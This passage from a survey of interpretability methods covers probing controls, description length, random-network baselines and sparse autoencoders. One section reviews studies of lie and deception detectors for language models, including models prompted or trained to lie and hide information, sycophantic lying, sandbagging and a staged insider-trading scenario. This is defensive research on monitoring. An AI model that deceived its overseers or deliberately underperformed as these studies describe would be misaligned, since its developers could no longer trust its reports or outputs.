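H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing them. H_q(T | R) is the probe's average surprise at the correct tag on new data, where surprise is −log₂ of the probability the probe gave to that tag. On average, this surprise can't be lower than H(T | R), so every probe gives a lower limit on the information, and the best probe gives the closest one. Deliberately weakening the probe only makes the estimate worse. In this view, there is no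 difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it.

Pimentel and colleagues add that memorization is part of knowing a language, since people have to learn words one at a time. They also object that control tasks look nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives each word the same tag everywhere, so the best solution is a lookup table that returns the tag seen in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. If u is the share of test words that are new and m is the share of those new words with the most common tag, the table's accuracy is 1 − u(1 − m).

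Measuring mutual information reveals very little about the network, as Pimentel and colleagues themselves show. If no two sentences produce identical activations, the activations determine the sentence, so they contain the same amount of information about parts of speech as the raw text. This would also be true of a network with random weights, as long as it kept different sentences distinct. A perfect probe would therefore reveal only facts about the language. Researchers usually want to know whether the network has put the information in a form that its later layers can easily use. Pimentel and colleagues accept that this "ease of extraction" is the better goal, but say that they have no definition of it. To measure it, a researcher has to limit what the probe can do.

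According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), Hewitt and colleagues proposed in 2021 to specify a family of probes in advance and measure how much a representation adds, for those probes, to what a baseline already provides.

Whether memorization matters depends on the claim. A probe that acts as a lookup table is good evidence that someone could tag words using the activations, but not that the network works out a word's part of speech from its context. Pimentel and colleagues' comparison separates these claims by measuring how much more information a probe could extract from BERT than from fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 bits with BERT, so context removed only 0.16 bits. BERT provided more information than fastText in just five of eleven languages.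 In theory it can never provide less, so the negative results reflect the difficulty of training good probes on limited data. For the labels of grammatical relations, which depend more on context, BERT provided more information in all eleven languages, by at most 12% of the initial uncertainty.

The case for stronger probes has gained some support since then. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tried to predict the final answer of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from its activations while it was still reasoning. A linear probe was right 31.85% of the time, compared with 87.98% for a probe that could combine activations from many tokens. Anyone who had tried only the linear probe would have concluded that the answer was barely present in the activations.

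Hewitt and Liang say that only the probe can learn a control task's random tags, because the tags carry no linguistic information. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, object that if accuracy on the control task depended on the probe alone, the same probe should do equally well on any network. They tested this on GPT-2 and on a copy of it with random parameters, using two ordinary probes and a prompting method. The prompting method trains a short sequence of artificial tokens that steers the frozen model into giving the tag as its next word.

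| Method | GPT-2, real tags (%) | GPT-2, random tags (%) | Random network, real tags (%) | Random network, random tags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

Accuracy on the random tags fell sharply for all three methods when GPT-2's parameters were random. The two ways of checking a probe also give conflicting results for prompting. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on GPT-2, which suggests that it memorizes the most, but on the random network it is barely more accurate than always giving the most common tag, which suggests that it learns the least by itself.

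Accuracy on a control task depends on both the probe and the activations, so it doesn't measure the probe's capacity alone. Hewitt and Liang relied on this dependence when they compared ELMo's layers. Selectivity is still useful for judging whether word identity could explain a probe's success on a particular layer, but it is a poor basis for ranking probing methods in general.

### Measuring the effort

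Voita and Titov's alternative measures how hard it is for a probe to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so a label with probability 0.5 takes one bit and one with probability 0.99 takes about 0.015 bits. The description length of the labels is the total number of bits needed to send them.

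Bob also needs the probe, and it would be cheating to leave out the cost of sending it. The online code avoids sending it by having both of them train the same probe as the labels arrive. Alice sends a small first block of t₁ labels at full price, which is log₂ K bits each when there are K possible labels. Both then train a probe on that block, and Alice uses it to send the second block. They retrain on everything sent so far, use the new probe for the third block, and continue until all n labels have arrived. If the blocks end at labels t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, the total is

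L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations), for i = 1 to S − 1

Voita and Titov's first block contained 0.1% of the data, and each later block roughly doubled the total. Every block after the first is held-out data for the probe that encodes it, so the total code length is shorter for probes that predict well after few examples. If the activations have a simple relationship to the labels, a probe can learn it early and encode the remaining labels in few bits. A random tag still takes many bits to encode until its word has appeared in an earlier block.

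They applied this to Hewitt and Liang's task with a large multilayer probe, whose selectivity is low.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Online code, real tags (kilobits) | Online code, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took nearly twice as many bits to encode. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten different probe settings. The probe was more accurate on the random tags in eight of them, but the real tags had the shorter description length in all ten. Description length also ranked layers 1 and 2 consistently, whereas their order by accuracy could change with the random seed.

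A second method, the variational code, includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights in the total and removes units that take more bits to describe than they save. It gave similar results. On layer 1, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, and the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes these two codes as the standard ways to compute description length for neural networks.

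ELMo's layer 1 is better than layer 2 by description length, because the real tags have a shorter code on layer 1, but worse by Hewitt and Liang's selectivity. A short code means that a probe can learn the tags easily from the layer, whether through word identity or through something more like a part of speech, while high selectivity means that word identity alone would not have made the probe as accurate.

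A short code can also come from an untrained network. In another experiment, Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random ones. Encoding the part-of-speech tags took 462 kilobits with layer 0, 192 with the trained layer 1 and 294 with the random layer 1. The random layer therefore gave 62% of the trained layer's saving, so even description length should be compared with that from an untrained network.

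### Comparing with random networks

A control task keeps the network and randomizes the labels. The opposite approach is to keep the real labels and randomize the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a formal test. The researcher chooses a score, such as the probe's accuracy on held-out data, and computes it for the trained network. The researcher then makes B copies of the network with new random weights, trains a probe on each copy in the same way, and computes

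p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

The null scores are the scores of the B random copies, and the 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the trained network itself. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 networks. Its chance of ranking first would be 1/(B + 1), which is also the smallest p-value the test can give. With 20 random copies this is 0.048, below the customary threshold of 0.05, and with 100 it is 0.0099. Without the added 1, a trained network that beat every copy would get a p-value of zero, however few copies there were.

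*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks in each.

The first task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using BERT's activations, averaged over each of 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. BERT may still represent sentiment, since its advantage over the random networks grew towards the later layers and a larger sample might have confirmed it. But under the usual comparison with guessing, every layer would have seemed to represent sentiment, and the random networks show that a probe can reach such a score even when the network it reads is untrained.

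The second task was part-of-speech tagging with BERT on 500 sentences. Only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat the baseline of always choosing the most common tag. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but the test measures only what the trained layers add. Much of the information is already in the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the network's input, and it survives a pass through random layers.

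The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small language model Pythia-160m and a dataset from Gurnee and Tegmark's study of whether language models represent space and time. Here the random networks kept Pythia's trained embeddings, and only the layers above them were randomized. Probes were scored by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that they predict. A probe on the raw embeddings, before any layer had processed the name, already scored about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the trained network scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, so Pythia does build up some spatial information, but a large part of the score comes from the embeddings.

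What such a test measures depends on the null model. The third test kept Pythia's trained embeddings, so it measures only what the upper layers add. Randomizing the embeddings too would have measured what training as a whole adds. The choice of null model may also help explain why words were easy to identify from a random network in Hewitt and Liang's experiment, which kept ELMo's trained word vectors, but hard to identify in Li and colleagues' experiment, which reset GPT-2's parameters.

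Sparse autoencoders trained on random networks raise a similar problem. Neither random networks nor control tasks show whether a probe will work on a different kind of text.

### How researchers use control tasks now

Researchers still use control tasks in their original form for properties of single words. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built one for part-of-speech tagging in six African languages and tested seven language models. Selectivity was positive on every layer for every language except Igbo, and highest in the middle and later layers. They could not use the same method for names of people and places, which may span several words, or for the topics of whole news articles, so they compared the models with untrained networks on those tasks.

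Other researchers have kept the principle but changed what the random labels are assigned to. A control should let the probe exploit whatever shortcut the real task offers, which is not always word identity. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. They took the activations at one point in the reasoning, inserted them into a run where the model had to answer the same question immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They then trained linear probes to predict this outcome from the activations. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the probes averaged 0.836 on held-out questions over 25 tasks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

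Insertion works more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls to test this. In the first, they gave all activations at the same position the same random label. Probes scored 0.615, so the activations do reveal something about position. In the second, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but removes any other link between activations and labels. Probes scored 0.552, so the real probes' advantage of 0.284 comes from something other than position. The real probe failed on one task with the model Qwen 2.5 7B, where it scored 0.524, slightly below the first control.

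*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a similar design for sequence tasks. It moves whole series of labels from one sequence to another, so each position keeps its usual mix of labels.

Many recent papers use a weaker check under the same or a similar name. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, and leaves out Hewitt and Liang's requirement that a recurring word keep its label. That requirement is essential for detecting a probe that has only memorized words. Suppose a probe is only a lookup table from words to tags. It does extremely well on Hewitt and Liang's control task, so its selectivity is low. If each occurrence of a word gets its own random tag instead, the table has nothing consistent to learn and scores no better than chance on the control task. Its selectivity then looks excellent, although it has learned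 only which tag goes with each word.

*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) uses the weaker kind of check. Its probes sort the activations of 13 language models into three classes, with accuracies from 0.69 to 0.91. Randomly shuffling the labels reduced average accuracy to 0.332, almost exactly chance. That result can rule out some mistakes, such as test labels leaking into the training data, but not a shortcut, because shuffling also destroys the link between the shortcut and the labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also shuffles labels, but adds a stronger safeguard by leaving entire types of scenario out of the probe's training data, so that the probe cannot succeed by recognizing a familiar setting.

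Correcting for a shortcut introduces its own error. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, used probes to test whether a model had seen a benchmark's questions during training. The probe tries to separate the suspect questions from others that the model had probably not seen, and any difference in wording between the two sets will help it. Braun therefore requires two controls: a task with random labels, and the strongest possible classifier that uses only the surface differences. The method also subtracts a baseline estimated from other sets of questions. When Braun re-estimated this baseline with different random splits of the data, it varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the chance variation that the test allowed for. Including this extra uncertainty raised the p-value of the study's one significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Selectivity is also a difference between two estimates,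 so its margin of error has to include the uncertainty in both the real probe and the control.

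## Do directions for truth and deception work on text they were not found on?

Researchers want probes for truth and deception to work where nobody has labels, for instance on a model that hides its aims from its developers. They have to train these probes on cases they can label, such as simple facts or lies told on instruction, so the probes are useful only if they also work on text unlike their training examples. By contrast, a part-of-speech probe only has to work on ordinary sentences, which linguists can label in large numbers.

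The simplest way to find a direction is to average a model's activations separately over true and false statements, then subtract one average from the other. A new statement's score is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching number in this difference. Logistic regression, the other common method, adjusts the numbers until the scores separate the two groups as well as possible.

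Both methods can pick up anything else that differs between the groups. Suppose that truth adds a vector u to a statement's activations and falsehood subtracts it, and that another property, such as sounding familiar, adds or subtracts a vector v in the same way. Let t be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let c be 1 for familiar statements and −1 for unfamiliar ones. If u and v are at right angles, each property holds for half of the extraction set, and their correlation there is ρ, then the difference between the averages points along u + ρv. A new statement's score is

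t|u|² + cρ|v|²

If the familiar statements in a new text are the false ones, then c = −t and the score is t(|u|² − ρ|v|²). When ρ|v|² is larger than |u|², the probe scores every false statement higher than every true one. Held-out statements from the original source have the same correlation ρ as the extraction set, so testing on them cannot reveal this problem.

### Probes that fail on the word "not"

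Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built six sets of true and false statements, 6,084 in all, about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. In a leave-one-dataset-out test, they trained probes on five sets and tested them on the sixth. A probe that tracks truth should be accurate on the sixth set whatever its topic. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the test on the language model LLaMA 30B, using small neural networks as probes and adding a seventh set about capital cities. On the model's last layer, accuracy on the left-out topic ranged from 0.72 to 0.97.

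They then negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Across three layers, probe accuracy was 0.81–0.83 on the original scientific facts and 0.37–0.41 on the negated ones. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have done better. A probe that ignored the negation and responded to whether the other words belong together would fail this way. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 0.53–0.60.

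The leave-one-dataset-out test did not reveal this because the seven sets differ in topic but contain few negations. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties a probe could have tracked and still passed the test, such as being true and written in the style of Wikipedia, or being true and commonly believed. They argue that more varied training data can rule out some of these properties but not all, because researchers can only use statements they can confidently label as true or false.

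Later work found better directions. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) reports a classifier that is 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on more complex lies. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), that paper explained the earlier failures by showing that truth occupies two dimensions of the activations, so a single direction found on affirmative statements can miss part of it. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negation depends more on the language model than on the probe, but it counts any score above chance as success.

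A model's activations can contain the truth of a negated statement even when the model answers badly. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes perfectly separated true from false negated statements about geography in two base models (models with only their initial training on text), but both models answered "False" almost every time.

Researchers still use leave-one-dataset-out tests. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) runs one on 15 models and five benchmarks, keeping all items from the same source question on one side of the split. The paper also found a small amount of ordinary overfitting when comparing the errors of probes on two different models. Two probes trained on the same items can learn the same chance patterns. Training them on separate halves of the data lowered the correlation between their errors by 0.043 for logistic regression, but made almost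 no difference for directions found by subtracting averages.

### Probes trained without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid the need for labels with a method called contrast-consistent search. It turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe p assigns each text a number between 0 and 1, and training minimizes the following loss, summed over all pairs:

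[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

Here x⁺ is the "yes" text and x⁻ the "no" text. The first term is small when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second is small when one of the numbers is close to 0, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. The hope was that few properties other than the model's knowledge would fit this pattern.

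Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that for every yes-or-no property of the questions, there is a probe with zero loss. For example, let h be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest, and set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term is then (h − h)² = 0, and the second is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0. A low loss therefore doesn't show that a probe has found knowledge rather than letter counts. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so the team tested this with experiments.

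They used film reviews and the language model Chinchilla 70B to test whether the probes separated positive reviews from negative ones. The probes did this well with ordinary prompts. The team then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the others, and accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the probes instead sorted the prompts by their last word with 100% accuracy. The team also tried a more natural distraction, a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice. The probes then predicted her opinion instead of the tone of the review, though they may only have detected whether the word she used matched the answer at the end of the prompt.

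Logistic regression trained on labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the information was in the activations. The unsupervised probes found whichever property was most prominent. Their loss on new reviews with the same added words would not have revealed the error, because the wrong property fits those reviews equally well.

Levinstein and Herrmann found the same failure without adding anything to the text. They trained contrast-consistent probes on pairs of plain and negated statements. The probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was only between 50% and 57%. On the last layer, the probes' average output was 0.97 for plain statements and 0.04 for negated ones, so they had mostly learned to detect negation.

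### From false statements to deception

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained a probe to detect deception, using true scientific statements paired with an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The same statements appear under both instructions, and the probe learns to predict from the activations which instruction the model received. The researchers tested the probe on staged scenarios, including one in which a model acting as a trading bot uses an inside tip and then has to report to its manager.

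Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, describe a probe originally reported to catch at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The method sets its alarm threshold using the probe's average score on each reply in a set of ordinary ones, but the code pooled the tokens from all the replies. With the error corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive replies in a role-playing test. At that rate, if one reply in a thousand were deceptive, about 7% of the probe's alarms would be correct, assuming the 1% false-alarm rate holds on the new text.

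Cooney and colleagues then compared two kinds of lying. In the first, a prompt gives the model a reason to lie about a fact it knows. In the second, they trained models to hide something, for example to treat the user as a woman while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. They scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

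The probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored 0.91 on prompted lying and 0.75 on trained lying. Its balanced accuracy, which depends on the threshold, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, so the threshold transferred even less well than the direction. The balanced accuracy of a new probe, which reads the activations when the model answers the follow-up question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When the team prompted the model to keep the gender secret instead of training it to, the older probe's balanced accuracy was still at chance and its AUROC was only 0.68, so it handled this kind of lie poorly even without the training. The follow-up probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that the training caused its later drop. In a comparison of 31 models, both probes detected prompted lying better in more capable models.

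*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) found that probes trained on one source of deceptive text missed information that was present in other scenarios. These probes scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading tests, and 0.606 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Probes trained on the target scenarios scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869.

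### Which differences break a probe?

Ying and colleagues tested whether probes trained on one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) also work on the others. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probes scored above 0.95 on the kind they were trained on and transferred well to the other four. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, where the model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.

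They also scored about 0.55 when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The dataset labels true statements as lies here because the user expects false ones. With these labels, a probe that tracked only literal truth would score close to 0, and one that tracked only whether the model did what the user expected would score close to 1.

A probe trained on all the kinds of text together did well on every one, so a single direction can fit them all. Ying and colleagues warn that such a direction may still miss kinds of lie that were not in the training data. They cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% in accuracy on new ones, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly. But more variety does not always help. When Cooney and colleagues gave the Goldowsky-Dill probe more varied training data,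 its median balanced accuracy on prompted lying fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

Ying and colleagues can explain almost all the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98) with one measure of similarity between the source probe w_A and a probe w_B trained on the target:

w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) × √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

Σ is the covariance matrix of the target activations, so the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data. We would expect a probe to do well when its scores closely follow those of a good target probe. Training w_B also requires labelled target data, so the measure cannot be used to predict performance on a kind of deception that nobody has labelled.

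*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about cues. The researchers told models to adopt one of 15 personas, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected false answers from each persona and true answers from the default assistant. A probe could separate these answers just by detecting the persona instruction, so they ran a second test in which both the true and false answers followed that instruction. On Llama 3.3 70B, the score of the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.862 in the first test to 0.438 in the second, and the follow-up probe's score fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

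The second test removes the clue from the instruction, but it also makes the true answer less likely than the false one and less faithful to the instruction. The team built further tests to separate these influences. In one, the model is told to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, but the correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones. Eight of the nine earlier probe versions scored below 0.5 on this test, so they apparently rated an answer as more true if it followed the instruction.

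Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on simple facts, negated facts, and questions where the model has instructions to answer incorrectly. It scored 0.980 on the first persona test and 0.976 on the second, although the training data contain no such personas. Across three models, the probe scored at least 0.900 on both persona tests. Its perfect scores on the tests for likelihood and obedience are weaker evidence than the persona scores, because the team designed the training data to remove those cues.

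The table compares each probe's score on one test with its score on a second test that changes the kind of text or removes a cue. Scores are AUROC except in the first row, which gives accuracy.

| Probe | First test | Score | Second test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levinstein and Herrmann, last layer | Scientific facts, left out of training | 0.826 | Negated scientific facts | 0.408 |
| Ying and colleagues, five kinds of truth | Same kind as in training | above 0.95 | Sycophantic lying | about 0.55 |
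| Goldowsky-Dill probe, in Cooney and colleagues | Prompted lying | 0.91 | Trained lying | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe, in Cooney and colleagues | Prompted lying | 0.87 | Trained lying | 0.75 |
| Goldowsky-Dill probe, in von Klinski and colleagues | Personas, instruction gives answer away | 0.862 | Personas, same instruction for both answers | 0.438 |
| New probe, in von Klinski and colleagues | Personas, instruction gives answer away | 0.980 | Personas, same instruction for both answers | 0.976 |

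There are probably more cues to find. On the model Gemma 4 31B, the follow-up probe was nearly perfect on all three tests for specific cues but scored 0.171 on the second persona test.

### Why are labels for deception hard to trust?

Researchers can check whether a statement is false, but a lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Deception also involves an aim, but doesn't require a false statement. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some models reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false. A probe for false statements tests for the wrong property in such cases.

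Real examples of models lying are scarce, so researchers stage them. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. Every lie therefore comes with an instruction to deceive, and a probe that detects only the instruction can pass a held-out test made the same way. For this reason, the paper also tests its probes on other types of lie.

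*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that many staged examples may not be deception. In one, the model plays a secret service agent who conceals a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false assurance, but also described its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if writing fiction. The insider-trading scenario is also a role-play, so it's unclear whether the model is trying to mislead anyone.

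A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They suggest that Gemini may have been sincere when it said it was Qwen. Training a model to lie has a similar problem, because a model that learns to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned only a reflex.

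Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an explicit plan to deceive is good evidence that the answer is deceptive. But labelling by written reasoning alone would count an answer as honest whenever the model deceived without writing down its intent. Cooney and colleagues used written reasoning to verify their trained liars, and acknowledge that this favoured a detector that reads the reasoning, which had the highest balanced accuracy at 0.82. They also note that researchers have to establish what a model believes before they can label a lie, so their test sets can include only lies that some method can already detect.

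Even the factual part of a label can be wrong. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check one published dataset of lies about hazardous science, and its output disagreed with the supposedly correct answer in 34% of the samples labelled as lies. If those samples were honest, a perfect detector would appear to miss about a third of the lies.

### Steering with a direction

Researchers also use directions to change what a model does. They add a direction, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model runs, for example to make its answers more truthful. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, steering vectors often transferred poorly to new kinds of prompts or even to slight rewordings. Their effects also varied widely among prompts of the original kind, and on some prompts the vectors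 had the opposite of the intended effect.

A direction that detects truth across many kinds of text may still be a poor choice for steering. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 8B on 1,024 held-out factual questions and measured the log-probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this relative log-probability by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, equivalent to about a 5% increase and a 7% decrease in the odds of the correct answer.

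## Do sparse autoencoder features keep their meaning on new data?

Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would avoid the stray cues that make probes for truth and deception unreliable. If an autoencoder learned a separate feature for each concept, researchers could detect one concept by using its feature and ignoring the rest.

### Two rounds of fitting

The method rests on the superposition hypothesis. This holds that a network represents more concepts than a layer has numbers, by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at a time. An autoencoder tries to recover these directions from a layer's activations h. Its encoder turns h into a sparse code z, a long list of numbers that are mostly zero, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation of the activations, ĥ:

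z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets negative numbers to zero or, in the common TopK design, keeps only a fixed number of the largest ones. Each number in z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to minimize the average of this loss over a large body of text:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

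The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature activations, which discourages codes that use many features. λ sets the balance between the two. TopK autoencoders do not need the second term. Researchers usually report explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than always predicting the average activation.

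The loss contains no labels, so a second round of fitting begins when a researcher looks for the features that match a concept. Suppose T₁ is a set of prompts that contain the concept and T₀ a set that do not. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, score each feature i by the difference in its average activation:

dᵢ = |average of zᵢ over T₁ − average of zᵢ over T₀|

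They keep the k features with the largest differences and train a logistic regression on those alone.

A typical dictionary has 131,072 features, so some may separate the two sets by luck. If a researcher picks one feature and sorts prompts by whether it fires, the finite-class bound allows a generalization gap of about 0.6 with 20 labelled prompts, but only 0.09 with 1,024. With a thousand prompts, the greater danger is a feature that tracks a real peculiarity of the labelled set. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82, although it fired mainly on punctuation. In that dataset, the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

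*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) addresses the lucky matches. It gives a classifier each feature along with a "knockoff", an artificial copy that resembles the feature statistically but has no link of its own to the labels. A feature counts as a discovery only if the classifier relies on it clearly more than on its copy. The paper also cites the classifier's 77.4% accuracy as evidence that the features carry real signal, but that is accuracy on the training data, where a classifier with 1,024 inputs would beat 50% even if the labels were random. Knockoffs also don't guard against the full stops, which do correlate with the labels in that dataset.

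### Probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether probes work better when trained on autoencoder features than on raw activations. They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. Working mainly with the language model Gemma 2 9B, they compared probes trained on 16 or 128 selected features with five ordinary methods that use the activations directly, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

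With so many autoencoders and settings to choose from, the autoencoder probe with the best test score would sometimes beat other methods by luck. The team therefore picked whichever method scored highest on validation data and only then measured it on test data. They did this with and without autoencoder probes among the options and compared the test scores.

Under ordinary conditions, the practitioner picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. When the team made the tasks harder, by cutting the training examples to as few as two or by making one class rare, the practitioner picked autoencoder probes for up to 40 tasks, but the average still did not improve. Autoencoder probes also showed no advantage when compared directly with logistic regression on partly mislabelled data. The team had earlier used test scores to decide which autoencoders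 to include, which if anything favoured the autoencoder probes.

In 2024, Bricken and colleagues reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on one dataset, using each feature's highest activation over all the tokens in a prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same method on 60 of their datasets, autoencoder probes won 19.6% of the time against probes that read only the last token. They won 8.7% of the time against a set of ordinary probes that included one able to combine tokens.

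Using few features helped in one case. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, about a quarter of the labels differed from those given by a panel of three language models. On those sentences, a classifier that used a single feature matched the panel's labels more often than a probe with 128 features, which matched them more often than logistic regression on the activations. The simplest classifier had apparently learned the fewest labelling mistakes. On the whole dataset, all three were about equally accurate.

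### The living-room feature

Kantamneni and colleagues also trained probes on eight tasks and tested them on altered inputs. Some were in another language, some named cartoon characters instead of historical figures, and some came from harder versions of the task. Logistic regression on the activations generally transferred better than the autoencoder probe.

The selection step may have picked irrelevant features. To check, the team took three tasks where the autoencoder probe transferred badly and selected eight features for each. One language model described the features, and a second, given information about how the new inputs would differ, ranked them by relevance. For the task of spotting the phrase "living room", the second model ranked "mentions of living rooms" first and a feature about the materials of scientific experiments last.

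Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC on the new inputs by 0.024 for living rooms and by 0.052 for a task about logical entailment. For recognizing politicians, the AUROC changed by 0.077. The paper calls this an increase, but also concludes that the probe needed all eight features, which makes sense only if the AUROC fell.

The gains were small compared with what the probes had lost on the new inputs. In the living-room task, where the new inputs were French translations, the best feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on the English prompts and 0.64 on the French ones. When the team translated "living room" into 15 languages, the feature fired most strongly on the English phrase and not at all on the French one. The selection step had found the right feature for the English data, and the description fitted that data too, but the feature was largely tied to English. Some features in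 Claude 3 Sonnet were broader and responded to the same concept in text and in images.

### Good features that the search missed

Unlike the fixed phrase "living room", many concepts that matter for safety take different forms in different settings. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied one such concept, whether a model has enough information to answer a question. They searched dictionaries of about 131,000 features from a version of Gemma 2 trained to follow instructions, looking for the single features that best predicted this. They chose the features by cross-validation on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages paired with questions that the passage may or may not answer.

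They then tested these features on four other datasets. IDK contains similar questions about short passages, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions. The other two were new. One contains questions about the result of an equation in which a variable may be undefined, and the other contains questions about the age of a person who may or may not be famous.

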